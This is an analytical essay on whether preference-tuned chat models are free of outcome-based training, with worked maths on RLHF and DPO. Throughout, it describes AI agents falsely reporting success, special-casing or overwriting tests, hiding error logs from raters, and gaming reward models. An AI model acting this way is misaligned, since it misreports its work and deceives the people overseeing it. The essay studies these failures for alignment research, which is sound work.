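# Whether RLHF-tuned chat models count as free of outcome-based training

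## How chat models are trained, and what "outcome-based" can mean

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer requests rather than just continue text. In much of this training, people compare responses, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This is called preference tuning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Whether preference tuning counts as training on outcomes matters to anyone who studies cheating by language models. Reward for results is an obvious possible cause of cheating, but it cannot explain cheating in a model that never received it.

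A hypothetical experiment shows where people disagree. Experimenters ask a chat model to repair a function. The model edits the code, the tests still fail, and the model replies that the code now works. The experimenters did no training of their own, and they write in their paper that the model was only prompted and had never been trained on task outcomes. A critic objects that the developer had tuned the model on human preferences, and that raters who never ran any code may have rewarded this kind of reply.

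Two published studies each come close to showing half of the case. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines agents (language models that act through tools) on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in email, calendar, payment and shopping apps, where a program checks the database's final state. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder. Agents recorded a verdict on their own work in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of these (75.8%) the verdict was "success". The percentage excludes two agent designs that always record success on completion, and 3,120 runs that ended without a verdict. Even with these exclusions, the study found fake success on a large scale in models that Advani did not train.

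In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave four OpenAI models a research checklist, showed them a low reward after each honest attempt, and told them to reflect on how to do better. Some then edited the checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. On a single attempt, gpt-4o did this 0.2% of the time and gpt-4o-mini never did in 10,000 trials. With repeated reflection, the rate ranged from 2% for gpt-4o-mini to as much as 97% for the most susceptible model. The paper describes this as gaming "without training on a curriculum of tasks". That phrase excludes only a sequence of gameable tasks that an earlier study had used for training, not the training OpenAI had already done, so shortening it to "without training" changes the claim. Two of the four models, o1-preview and o1-mini, are reasoning models, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) points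 out that OpenAI's own documentation describes reinforcement learning for such models.

### The stages of training

Developers train a chat model in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes all the stages as one kind of update, in which a coefficient determines whether the log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) is raised or lowered, and how strongly. The stages differ in where the text comes from and in what determines the coefficient.

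In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Every token is weighted by the same coefficient, 1, so a false sentence counts as much as a true one. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes asking the base version of Llama 3.1 405B to complete a sentence naming the American president in 2006. The model supplied the name and then produced fragments of web pages.

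In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues with the same kind of update on a smaller collection of prompts with good responses. The coefficient is still 1, and the developer exercises judgement by choosing the examples. That choice can depend on outcomes. In one variant that Wang and colleagues describe, the developer samples several answers from the model, checks them, and fine-tunes only on the correct ones, so the coefficient is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Examples selected this way are outcome-filtered data, even though a description of the training might simply call it fine-tuning.

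Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between responses. Lambert writes that it mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to quantify. He also notes that, unlike supervised fine-tuning, it applies the training signal to the whole response and teaches the model which responses to avoid.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest stage. A program computes the reward by checking whether a final answer matches the reference or whether code passes its test suite. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, made the method widely known. Not every developer always follows this order. DeepSeek, for example, made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

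### Preference tuning in InstructGPT

InstructGPT is the historical template for preference tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built it from the base model GPT-3. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and trained the model in three steps.

1. Contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
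2. Contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings to predict which output a contractor would prefer.
3. The fine-tuned model produced responses to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to score higher.

Most of the comparisons involved outputs of the supervised model. Because the researchers could repeat the last two steps, some involved outputs of models that had already gone through step 3. Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

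No unit test or reference answer enters the reward in these three steps. Most of the prompts also called for responses with little to check. Text generation made up 45.6% of them, open questions 12.4% and brainstorming 11.2%, while requests about code were reportedly very rare. InstructGPT is therefore about as clean an example of preference tuning as any published, but it is a poor guide to what happens when raters judge a lot of code.

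### The mathematics of preferences

A reward model needs some assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out along with the rest of the RLHF pipeline. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$. If two responses to the same prompt have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

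$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{\exp(r_1)}{\exp(r_1) + \exp(r_2)}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance. The developer fits the reward model so that its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. The reward for admitting failure is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards for other replies, and it depends on which reply raters chose when they compared an admission with an alternative.

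The language model $\pi$ then trains to earn a high score without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new model and its probability under the reference. A larger $\beta$ penalizes divergence from the reference more heavily. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

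This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}.$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows how a reward can change behaviour. As an invented example, suppose that after failing at a task the reference model admits failure 90% of the time and claims success 10% of the time, and that the reward model scores the false claim 1 point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of a false claim grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and its share rises from 10% to 45%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 and the share rises to nearly 100%. If the reward model instead scores the admission 1 point higher, the false claim's share falls to about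 1.5% at $\beta = 0.5$. A modest but consistent preference among raters, in either direction, can therefore become a large change in behaviour.

The solution has the same form wherever $r$ comes from. A developer can set $r$ to a reward model's score, or to 1 for code that passes its tests and 0 for code that fails. People who consider preference tuning a kind of outcome-based training can cite this in support. Their opponents reply that whether training is outcome-based depends entirely on the source of $r$.

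Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches for the same target without a separate reward model. They rearrange the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the model that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, the term cancels. What remains is a loss that the developer can compute directly from a fixed collection of pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

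$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the current model orders wrongly. The model does not have to generate new responses during training.

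DPO complicates any attempt to sort models by whether they have "had RL". Rafailov and colleagues call their method free of reinforcement learning, and as a procedure it is. But under the Bradley-Terry assumption it has the same optimum as RLHF, so a classification that counts RLHF models as RL-trained and DPO models as not reflects a difference in how that optimum is computed. The DPO loss also has the same form wherever its preference pairs come from. A human may have preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, or $y_w$ may have passed a test suite that $y_l$ failed, in which case the pairs are outcome-filtered data.

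### Outcome and process, broad and narrow

The distinction between outcome supervision and process supervision comes from research on mathematical reasoning, chiefly by Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023). Outcome supervision gives feedback on the final result of a solution, while process supervision gives feedback on the individual steps. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by when reward arrives. An outcome reward model gives the whole response a single score at the last token, and every earlier token gets zero. A process reward model gives scores at the boundaries between reasoning steps, so a step can score well even if the final answer is wrong, or poorly even if it is right.

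Judged only by when the reward is given, ordinary RLHF counts as outcome supervision, because the reward model gives one score to a complete response. In the broad sense, outcome-based training is any training whose reward depends on the finished output and not on how it was produced. In the narrow sense, the reward must also come from a check of the task result, such as unit tests or a reference answer. InstructGPT had outcome-based training in the broad sense, but the three steps above included none in the narrow sense. Much of the disagreement over "only prompted" models arises because writers use one sense and readers assume the other.

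Recent papers mostly use the narrow sense, often without saying so. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces outcome-based training as training in which a verifier can check the expression, the path or the program. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares reasoning models with the models they were trained from, including DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 32B, and calls the earlier models "pre-RL". Here "RL" means reasoning training with verifiable rewards, so the label doesn't establish whether the earlier models had gone through RLHF. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) follows the same usage for instruction-tuned models from late 2024, because verifiable rewards were not yet a standard part of post-training. Thaman's benchmark paper lists RLHF among reinforcement learning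 methods in its introduction but later labels DeepSeek-V3 "SFT-focused", in contrast to R1-Zero. These labels are adequate for the papers' own comparisons but misleading when quoted as descriptions of a model's entire training.

### One coding task, four graders

A small example makes the difference concrete. A user asks for a repair to a function that computes the median of a list. The function works for lists of odd length but returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, where the right answer is 2.5, and a test with that list fails. Consider four replies:

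- a real repair, with a true statement that the function works;
- code that still returns 3, with an admission that even-length lists still fail;
- the same failing code, with a claim that all tests pass (fake success);
- code that returns 2.5 only when the input is exactly 1, 2, 3, 4, with a claim that the function is fixed (specification gaming).

| Grader | What the score depends on | Effect on the four replies |
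|---|---|---|
| Rater who reads the reply but does not run the code | The request, the code as text, the explanation | The real repair scores well, but fake success and the special-cased code may look just as good; the admission may look less helpful or more trustworthy |
| Reward model | The same text | Reproduces what raters tended to choose, mistakes included |
| Unit test | The value the code returns for the listed input | The real repair and the special-cased code earn full reward; the admission and the fake success both earn zero |
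| Step-by-step grader | Each step: diagnosis, edit, rerun of the test, report | Sound diagnosis can earn credit even if the code fails; special-casing and a claim of success without a passing test can lose it |

A rater who only reads the response can reward a false sentence, while a unit test doesn't check the sentence at all and can reward bad code. A rater who runs the tests before choosing has the strengths of both, but this makes the two senses of "outcome-based" harder to separate, because a check of the result has then influenced a human preference. Nothing in the procedure shown in the table prevents raters from favouring fake success over an admission of failure, but whether they do is a matter for experiment.

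If both failing replies in the unit-test row get a reward of 0, the exact solution given earlier keeps their probabilities in the same ratio as in the reference model. In theory, then, a reward that checks only the code doesn't change how often the model admits failure when it fails. Feng and colleagues tested something close to this on an arithmetic puzzle. They started with a small model that already tended to report its failures, then trained it 20 separate times with a reward for correct answers alone. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%, with ten runs ending above the starting model's rate and ten below. Their training had no KL penalty, so the exact solution does not strictly apply. When they added such a penalty on failed but well-formed responses, the results varied much less between runs.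 In groups of attempts that mixed successes with failures, the update also pushed down the probability of the words used in failure reports, because those words occurred in attempts that earned nothing. The assumption that a unit-test reward leaves honesty unchanged is therefore roughly right for the average of many runs but predicts individual runs poorly.

There are three possible answers to the original dispute. The first is that a model with only preference tuning is free of outcome-based training, because its reward never came from checking task results. The second is that preference tuning is itself outcome-based training, with a rater as the grader, because the reward is given for a finished response and a convincing false report can earn it. The third is that the question rarely arises in the form the experimenters assume, because few chat models have had only preference tuning. Most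 have also had verifiable rewards, outcome-filtered data or distillation (training on another model's outputs).

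## The case that preference-tuned models are free of outcome-based training

A researcher who writes that a chat model was "only prompted" may mean that nobody had rewarded the model for passing a test or finishing a task, so its cheating can't come from that kind of reward. This claim is about outcome-based training in the narrow sense, and it is correct for a model trained like InstructGPT. Readers can easily take it for the broader claim that nothing in the model's training had rewarded fake success. The arguments for exempting preference-tuned models concern the source of their reward, the content of the preference data, the limited force of the training and the needs of experimenters. All of them support the narrow claim better than the broad one.

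### The source of the reward

In preference tuning, a rater judges how good a response is, and for many prompts the reward can only come from such a judgement. *Lecture 5* of the course accompanying Lambert's RLHF Book gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, where the score depends on someone's judgement of clarity, accuracy and completeness. No program can check such an answer the way AppWorld checks a database.

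Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI earlier that year, built an argument on this difference in an August 2024 post titled *RLHF is just barely RL*. He contrasted RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo played many games, its training favoured whatever won, and it became stronger than the best human players. Karpathy then imagined training the same program by RLHF. People would look at pairs of board positions and pick the one they liked better. A reward model would learn from perhaps 100,000 of these comparisons, and the program would learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly. He expected this to fail because people may misjudge who is winning from looking at a position. Worse, the optimization would soon find odd positions, unlike any in the comparisons, that the reward model happened to score very highly.

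He argued that chat models have the same kind of reward model, which measures "what looks good to humans" rather than whether the model solved the problem. He added that nobody had yet convincingly shown reinforcement learning with real rewards on a language model, in an open domain and at production scale. That remark is now out of date, since by December 2025, in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, he was describing verifiable rewards as a new stage of training that had taken up much of the computing power originally meant for pretraining. The distinction between the two kinds of reward still holds, and is if anything easier to draw now that they belong to separate stages.

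The AlphaGo contrast supports the modest claim well. Winning a game is a check of the result, and RLHF on chat has no equivalent. But Karpathy was writing about how capable RLHF can make a model, and the weakness he criticizes counts against the larger claim. If raters reward whatever looks good, they may reward a failed repair with a confident report. He still thought RLHF useful, partly because a rater who could not write a good poem about paperclips can still pick the best of several. That advantage shrinks when the response is a function that the rater would have to run to judge. He also mentions an opposing effect, which is that a reward model strong enough to detect when a model is making things up can score the invention low and so discourage it.

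Whether the modest claim implies the larger one is a question of logic, and it doesn't. Take a task $x$ that the model has failed, a reply $y_{\text{claim}}$ that reports success, and a reply $y_{\text{admit}}$ that is otherwise the same but reports the failure. Let

$$\Delta(x) = r(x, y_{\text{claim}}) - r(x, y_{\text{admit}}).$$

The modest claim is that no check of the task result went into $r$. The larger claim is that $\Delta$ is not positive on tasks the model fails. Suppose two developers tune the same reference model on the judgements of raters who never run code. The first developer's raters distrust unsupported claims, which makes $\Delta$ negative, while the second's like confident endings, which makes it positive. As the earlier example of a failed task showed, a one-point gap can make false claims much rarer or much more common, depending on its sign. Both models are free of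 outcome-based training in the narrow sense, but the second model had an incentive to fake success.

The implication also fails in the other direction. A unit test gives $\Delta = 0$ on failing code, so a model can receive a lot of outcome-based training in the narrow sense without being directly rewarded for the false sentence.

### The content of the preference data

Classic preference data consist mostly of conversation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that general English made up 81.99% of the human comparisons used to train that widely used model family, multilingual data 5.19%, coding 6.93%, and reasoning and tools 5.89%. Annotators talked with the models for an average of 3.8 turns and compared responses at each turn. The responses averaged 284 tokens.

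Standard RLHF gives a model little practice at the steps an agent takes to game a benchmark. Lambert points out that it has no state transitions. An episode is one prompt and one completion, and the completion does not determine what the model sees next. An agent that games a coding task might list the files, find the tests, edit one of them and run the suite again. Training can reinforce that sequence only if the model can carry it out during training and the reward arrives at the end. Rui Wu and Ruixiang Tang of Rutgers University write in *From Rebound to Remedy* that when the reward comes from running a program, the model interacts with an execution environment, which opens up "attack surfaces absent in standard RLHF".

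On this point, the case for exemption goes somewhat further than the modest claim. Whatever raters preferred, there is good reason to doubt that training on chat comparisons taught a model to search an environment for exploits. That doubt doesn't extend to faking success, which needs no environment, only a sentence at the end of a reply, and chat training gives a model plenty of practice at writing those.

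Lambert warns that preference data can put too much weight on sounding supportive or confident relative to being accurate. He also reports that RLHF generalizes across domains far better than supervised fine-tuning. So if raters rewarded confident endings in conversation, the habit could plausibly appear when the same model repairs code, though we can't tell from the make-up of the data whether it does. About one in eight of Meta's comparisons also came from coding or from reasoning and tools, where raters were most likely to have seen a failed task.

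### The limited force of the training

In its original form, DPO trains a model on fixed pairs of responses. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) notes that the experiments that introduced DPO all used preference data from other models. The model generates no responses of its own during such training, so it can't produce a trick by chance, be rewarded for it and then use it more often.

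That protection weakens when developers collect fresh pairs from the model they are training. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from late 2024, used about a million of these "on-policy" preference pairs, according to Lambert. If the model has picked up a trick by the time its developer collects the pairs, replies that use the trick can appear in them and be preferred. Old pairs can also do damage. Where raters preferred a reply that contained fake success, DPO makes similar replies more likely, even if the model had not discovered the trick itself.

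RLHF lets the model generate its own responses, but the KL penalty holds it near its starting point and developers stop early. Karpathy put the limit at a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Beyond that, he wrote, a model may start to answer many prompts with a nonsensical string of repeated words because the reward model happens to score it highly. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* calls supervised fine-tuning and RLHF thin, short stages. In his view, developers can optimize against verifiable rewards for much longer because a model cannot exploit them. Lambert reports that many developers also dropped the KL penalty as their reasoning runs grew longer.

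A KL penalty restrains some behaviours much more than others, however. Suppose the reference model shows a behaviour with probability $p$, and training makes the behaviour universal while leaving the responses that show it in the same proportions as before. The divergence from the reference model is then

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

For a false report that the reference model already gives after 10% of its failures, this comes to about 2.3. For an elaborate exploit that it would produce once in a million attempts, it comes to about 13.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalties are 0.23 and 1.38 reward points. If the reward model scores each behaviour 1 point above the alternative, making the false report universal increases the net reward, but making the exploit universal reduces it. A short run would probably never sample the exploit anyway. The restraints on RLHF are therefore a good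 reason to expect few exotic exploits from it, but they give little reason to expect honest reports.

The number of steps is not very reassuring either. Wu and Tang trained two small models on LeetCode programming problems and allowed them to overwrite the function that ran the tests. After about 25 steps, both models had begun to replace the tests with print statements that always passed. This also counts against Karpathy's description of verifiable rewards as impossible to game. A few hundred steps can evidently be enough to learn a trick that increases reward, although learning rates and batch sizes differ too much between training runs to compare step counts directly.

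Early stopping is also awkward evidence that preference-tuned models are free of outcome-based training. Karpathy's reason for stopping is that the model has begun to game the reward model. Lambert calls this over-optimization unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. Stopping early limits how far the model follows a bad incentive, but the incentive remains in the reward model.

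### A starting point for experiments

The remaining argument is practical, since anyone who wants to know what verifiable rewards do to a model needs a model trained without them. A base model is an awkward choice because pretrained models are not good at following instructions, according to Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). The other option is a chat model whose developers stopped at fine-tuning and preference tuning.

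Wu and Tang give this reasoning in an appendix to their April 2026 paper. They used Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about 3 billion. They say both came out within a short period in late 2024, so their pretraining data and tuning practices were comparable. More importantly, they say, both models belong to the last generation before verifiable rewards became a standard part of post-training, a change they date from DeepSeek-R1. Earlier reinforcement learning might interact with the hacking they wanted to study, or mask it. With models from before the change, they write, any hacking emerges "de novo" from the training in their experiments.

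This is sensible for a before-and-after comparison, and it doesn't depend on the larger claim. Wu and Tang also ran the training without write access to the tests. If test-rewriting dominates only in the run that allows it, the new reward is the obvious explanation, even if raters had once encouraged some false reports. They then repeated the experiment with two Qwen3 models, which they class as "post-RL", and those also collapsed into hacking. Earlier training on verifiable rewards was evidently not needed for the models to start hacking, and it did not prevent them from doing so.

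The evidence that the two main models had no such rewards is weaker than the label suggests, because it rests on the models' generation rather than on a documented training history. Microsoft released Phi-4-mini in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek-R1. Wu and Tang cite the *Phi-4 Technical Report* for it, but that report covers the larger phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. Microsoft used a language model to select phi-4's fine-tuning responses, then applied DPO to pairs built by rejection sampling (generating several responses and filtering them) and by a language model's evaluation. This description mentions no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but it leaves open whether checks of results helped to select the data. A date in late 2024 doesn't rule out such rewards either, since Lambert describes a final stage of Tülu 3 that used them on about 10,000 prompts.

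The training curves also cast doubt on the phrase "de novo". From the first step, before the new reward could have taught them much, the models in Wu and Tang's experiment tried to overwrite the test function in a large fraction of attempts, although no prompt had told them to. Wu and Tang count these as failed hacking. The early overwrites contained real assertions, which the models' own solutions then failed, so some of them may just reflect a habit of writing tests alongside code. Print statements that always passed became the main form of overwrite later, plausibly because of the new reward. But the models already tended to rewrite the tests, and that tendency must have come from pretraining, fine-tuning or preference tuning. Even if the models had no earlier training with a verifiable reward, we still wouldn't know which of the three was responsible.

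## The case that preference tuning is outcome-based training with a rater as the grader

People who count preference tuning as outcome-based training argue that a rater does the same job as a unit test, though the two miss different errors. The rater judges a finished response and usually sees only part of what happened, so a response can earn the reward by looking successful.

The argument depends on a gap between what raters see and what happened, which can mislead even careful raters. OpenAI found such a gap in its earliest work on learning from human preferences.

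### A robot hand in front of a camera

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, without giving them the game score or the task's own reward. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. A reward model fitted to their choices supplied the agents' reward.

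OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that announced the method, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera. Raters had trouble judging depth from a flat image, so they could mistake this for a real grasp. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

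No program checked whether the hand held anything, so this robot had no outcome-based training in the narrow sense. It still learned to fake success, because an apparent grasp earned the same reward as a real one. OpenAI fixed the problem by giving the raters a better view, without changing the algorithm.

The case doesn't fit the broad definition neatly either. These raters watched behaviour rather than finished results, and the reward model assigned a reward to each moment of a clip. The raters were still misled because they saw the behaviour from only one side. Their limited view seems to have mattered more than the timing of the reward.

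Christiano and colleagues ran into a milder form of the same limit. The standard versions of their robot tasks penalize large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, but the researchers removed the penalty because a rater can't see torque in a video. In a coding task, a rater likewise can't see anything they don't open, such as a test log or a file the model changed.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" includes a comparison that quite directly supports treating the rater as a grader. A program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward replaced the human raters, and the rest of the method stayed the same. On the robot tasks, human feedback was typically only slightly less effective than the program's, so a person and a program can evidently fill the same role in the algorithm.

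But raters don't always grade the same things as automated checks, which is a reason not to treat them as merely unreliable unit tests. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it gets little reward to learn from. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing, and agents trained on their judgements did better than agents trained on the game's own reward with a standard algorithm. A rater can give credit for a sensible approach that hasn't yet worked, which a check of the final result can't do.

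### How much checking is enough

False reports can increase a model's expected reward even if raters catch some of them. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the amount of checking affects this.

In a hypothetical example, a rater compares two replies to the same repair task. The replies contain different code and both repairs fail, but one reply falsely states that all tests pass, while the other admits the failure. Raters choose the false claim 80% of the time when they don't run the tests and 5% of the time when they do. The 5% allows for rater mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random in 10% of comparisons, which would lead even a rater who always checks to pick the wrong reply 5% of the time.

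If raters run the tests in a share $c$ of comparisons, the false claim wins with probability

$$P = 0.80(1-c) + 0.05c = 0.80 - 0.75c.$$

With 30% checking, it wins 57.5% of the time. The reward model sees only the text of the replies, so it can't tell which comparisons involved a check, and it fits one reward gap to the overall rate. Turning the Bradley-Terry formula around gives

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \ln\frac{0.575}{0.425} \approx 0.30.$$

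Even with a gap this small, the exact solution given earlier multiplies the odds of the false claim relative to the honest reply by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, which is about 20 at a KL weight of $\beta = 0.1$. The table uses this $\beta$ and the earlier reference model, which claims success after 10% of its failures.

| Comparisons checked | False claim wins | Reward gap | Odds of a false claim multiplied by | Failures reported as successes |
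|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | +1.39 | about 1 million | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 65% | +0.62 | about 490 | 98% |
| 30% | 57.5% | +0.30 | about 20 | 70% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 60% | 35% | −0.62 | about 1/490 | 0.02% |

The break-even point is checking 40% of comparisons. At 60%, training nearly eliminates the false claim, even though raters still prefer it in about a third of comparisons. A developer who checked 30% might reasonably consider that a lot, but the resulting model would still misreport most of its failures.

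At $\beta = 0.5$, 30% checking multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and false reports rise from 10% to 17% of failures. The break-even point, however, doesn't depend on $\beta$. If the false claim wins a share $u$ of unchecked comparisons and a share $v$ of checked ones, with $u$ above one half and $v$ below it, break-even is at

$$c^* = \frac{u - 0.5}{u - v}.$$

With $v$ at 5%, raters need to check 18% of comparisons if a claim wins 60% of the unchecked ones, and 53% if it wins all of them. So a developer doesn't have to verify everything, which is encouraging for preference tuning. If raters who don't check already prefer the admission, no checking is necessary.

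The encouraging result assumes that checks are spread evenly across tasks. If raters run the tests on short functions but skip them on long ones, a reward model can learn to favour honesty on short functions and confidence on long ones, because it can distinguish the two. An overall checking rate of 60% would then include long functions that are never checked, and the table's top row applies to those.

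Checking also takes raters' time, which was already a large part of the cost in 2017. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a typical Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage, with each judgement taking a few seconds. Running and understanding a test suite takes much longer, so a developer who pays for more checking will probably get fewer comparisons.

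### What raters believe about what they can't see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show how a bias like the 80% in the example can arise in raters who choose sensibly but have incomplete information (partial observability). They cite ChatGPT's web browsing, where users could rate an answer without seeing the pages the model had read, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on those ratings.

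In this model, $s$ is everything that happened during a task and $G(s)$ is its true value to the rater. The rater sees only an observation of $s$ and forms a probabilistic belief about what happened. Averaging the true value over that belief gives $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$, which is how good the work looks to the rater. Standard RLHF treats raters as if they had seen everything. It therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, instead of $G$, given unlimited comparisons and observations that are fully determined by $s$.

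The repair task shows what this means. Suppose (these numbers are also invented) that a working repair is worth 4 to the user, an admitted failure 1, and a failure disguised as a success −2. A rater who believes a claim of success with probability $q$ values it at

$$4q - 2(1-q) = 6q - 2.$$

This is more than 1 whenever $q$ is above one half, so even a rater who dislikes false claims more than any other kind of reply will prefer an unchecked claim to an admission if the claim is more likely true than not. At $q = 0.8$, the rater values the claim at 2.8, which is 4.8 too high if the claim is false and 1.2 too low if it is true.

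Lang and colleagues define these two errors as

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)),$$

and average each over everything a policy does (a policy is a model's way of acting). They then name two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: raters overestimate the policy's work more than the reference policy's, and the work looks better to them overall.
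- *Overjustification*: raters underestimate the policy's work less, but its true value is lower, because the policy spends effort on making a good impression.

Fake success is a case of deceptive inflation. Overjustification would occur if a model really fixed the function and pasted the complete test log into its reply to prove it. Having to scroll past pages of output lowers the reply's true value to the user from 4 to, say, 3.5. But the log also removes all doubt that the fix works, so the reply's apparent value rises from 2.8 to 3.5. Training therefore favours it over the shorter reply, which the user would have preferred.

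Their main theorem compares two policies. One is best by true value but doesn't look best to raters, and the other looks best to raters but isn't best by true value. The theorem states that the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. The reason is fairly simple. Let $J$ be a policy's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent value. The difference between them is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate:

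$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-.$$

Switching from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side grows. The right side can grow only if raters overestimate more or underestimate less. Lang and colleagues extend the result to DPO because DPO fits the same judgements.

In one worked example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics chips, while a rater reads the log. The agent can add a short command that discards error messages. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater has to guess whether the agent never tried to install it or failed and hid the error. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors.

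More suspicious raters don't fully solve the problem. In the other example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and a successful installation leaves the log empty by default. If the rater distrusts an empty log, the agent learns to print long reports that the user doesn't want, but if the rater trusts one, the agent learns to skip the installation, which also leaves the log empty. In the two settings that Lang and colleagues tabulate for this example, ordinary RLHF never produced the best behaviour, which was to install NumPy with default logging. A version given the rater's beliefs produced it in both, but its agent still hid errors in one of the two CUDA settings. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log with or without the error-hiding command, so the rater's choices can't show how much the command matters.

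A rater who knows the model's track record can still reward false claims. Suppose a model fixes 60% of functions but claims success every time. A rater who knows this gives each claim a 60% chance of being true and values it at 1.6, which is still more than the 1 for an admission of failure, so the false claims keep being rewarded. An honest version of the same model would be worth 2.8 on average, against 1.6 for the one that always claims success, but a rater comparing single replies at a fixed level of trust doesn't take that difference into account. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between apparent and true value disappears if the rater knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, but they call that case unrealistic.

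The theorem concerns fully optimized policies, and the experiments use small artificial environments with simulated raters, so neither is direct evidence about chat models. The theorem's "at least one" allows for a model that explains itself too much but never misleads anyone. Lang and colleagues also leave out models that directly tell raters how a task went, as a model does when it falsely reports "all tests pass." The mathematics should carry over if the reply counts as part of what happened, but the result then depends on how much raters trust what the model says. The theorem shows that preference tuning can reward fake success even when raters are sensible. For evidence that this happens with real language models, Lang and colleagues cite experiments by others, including Wen and colleagues (2024).

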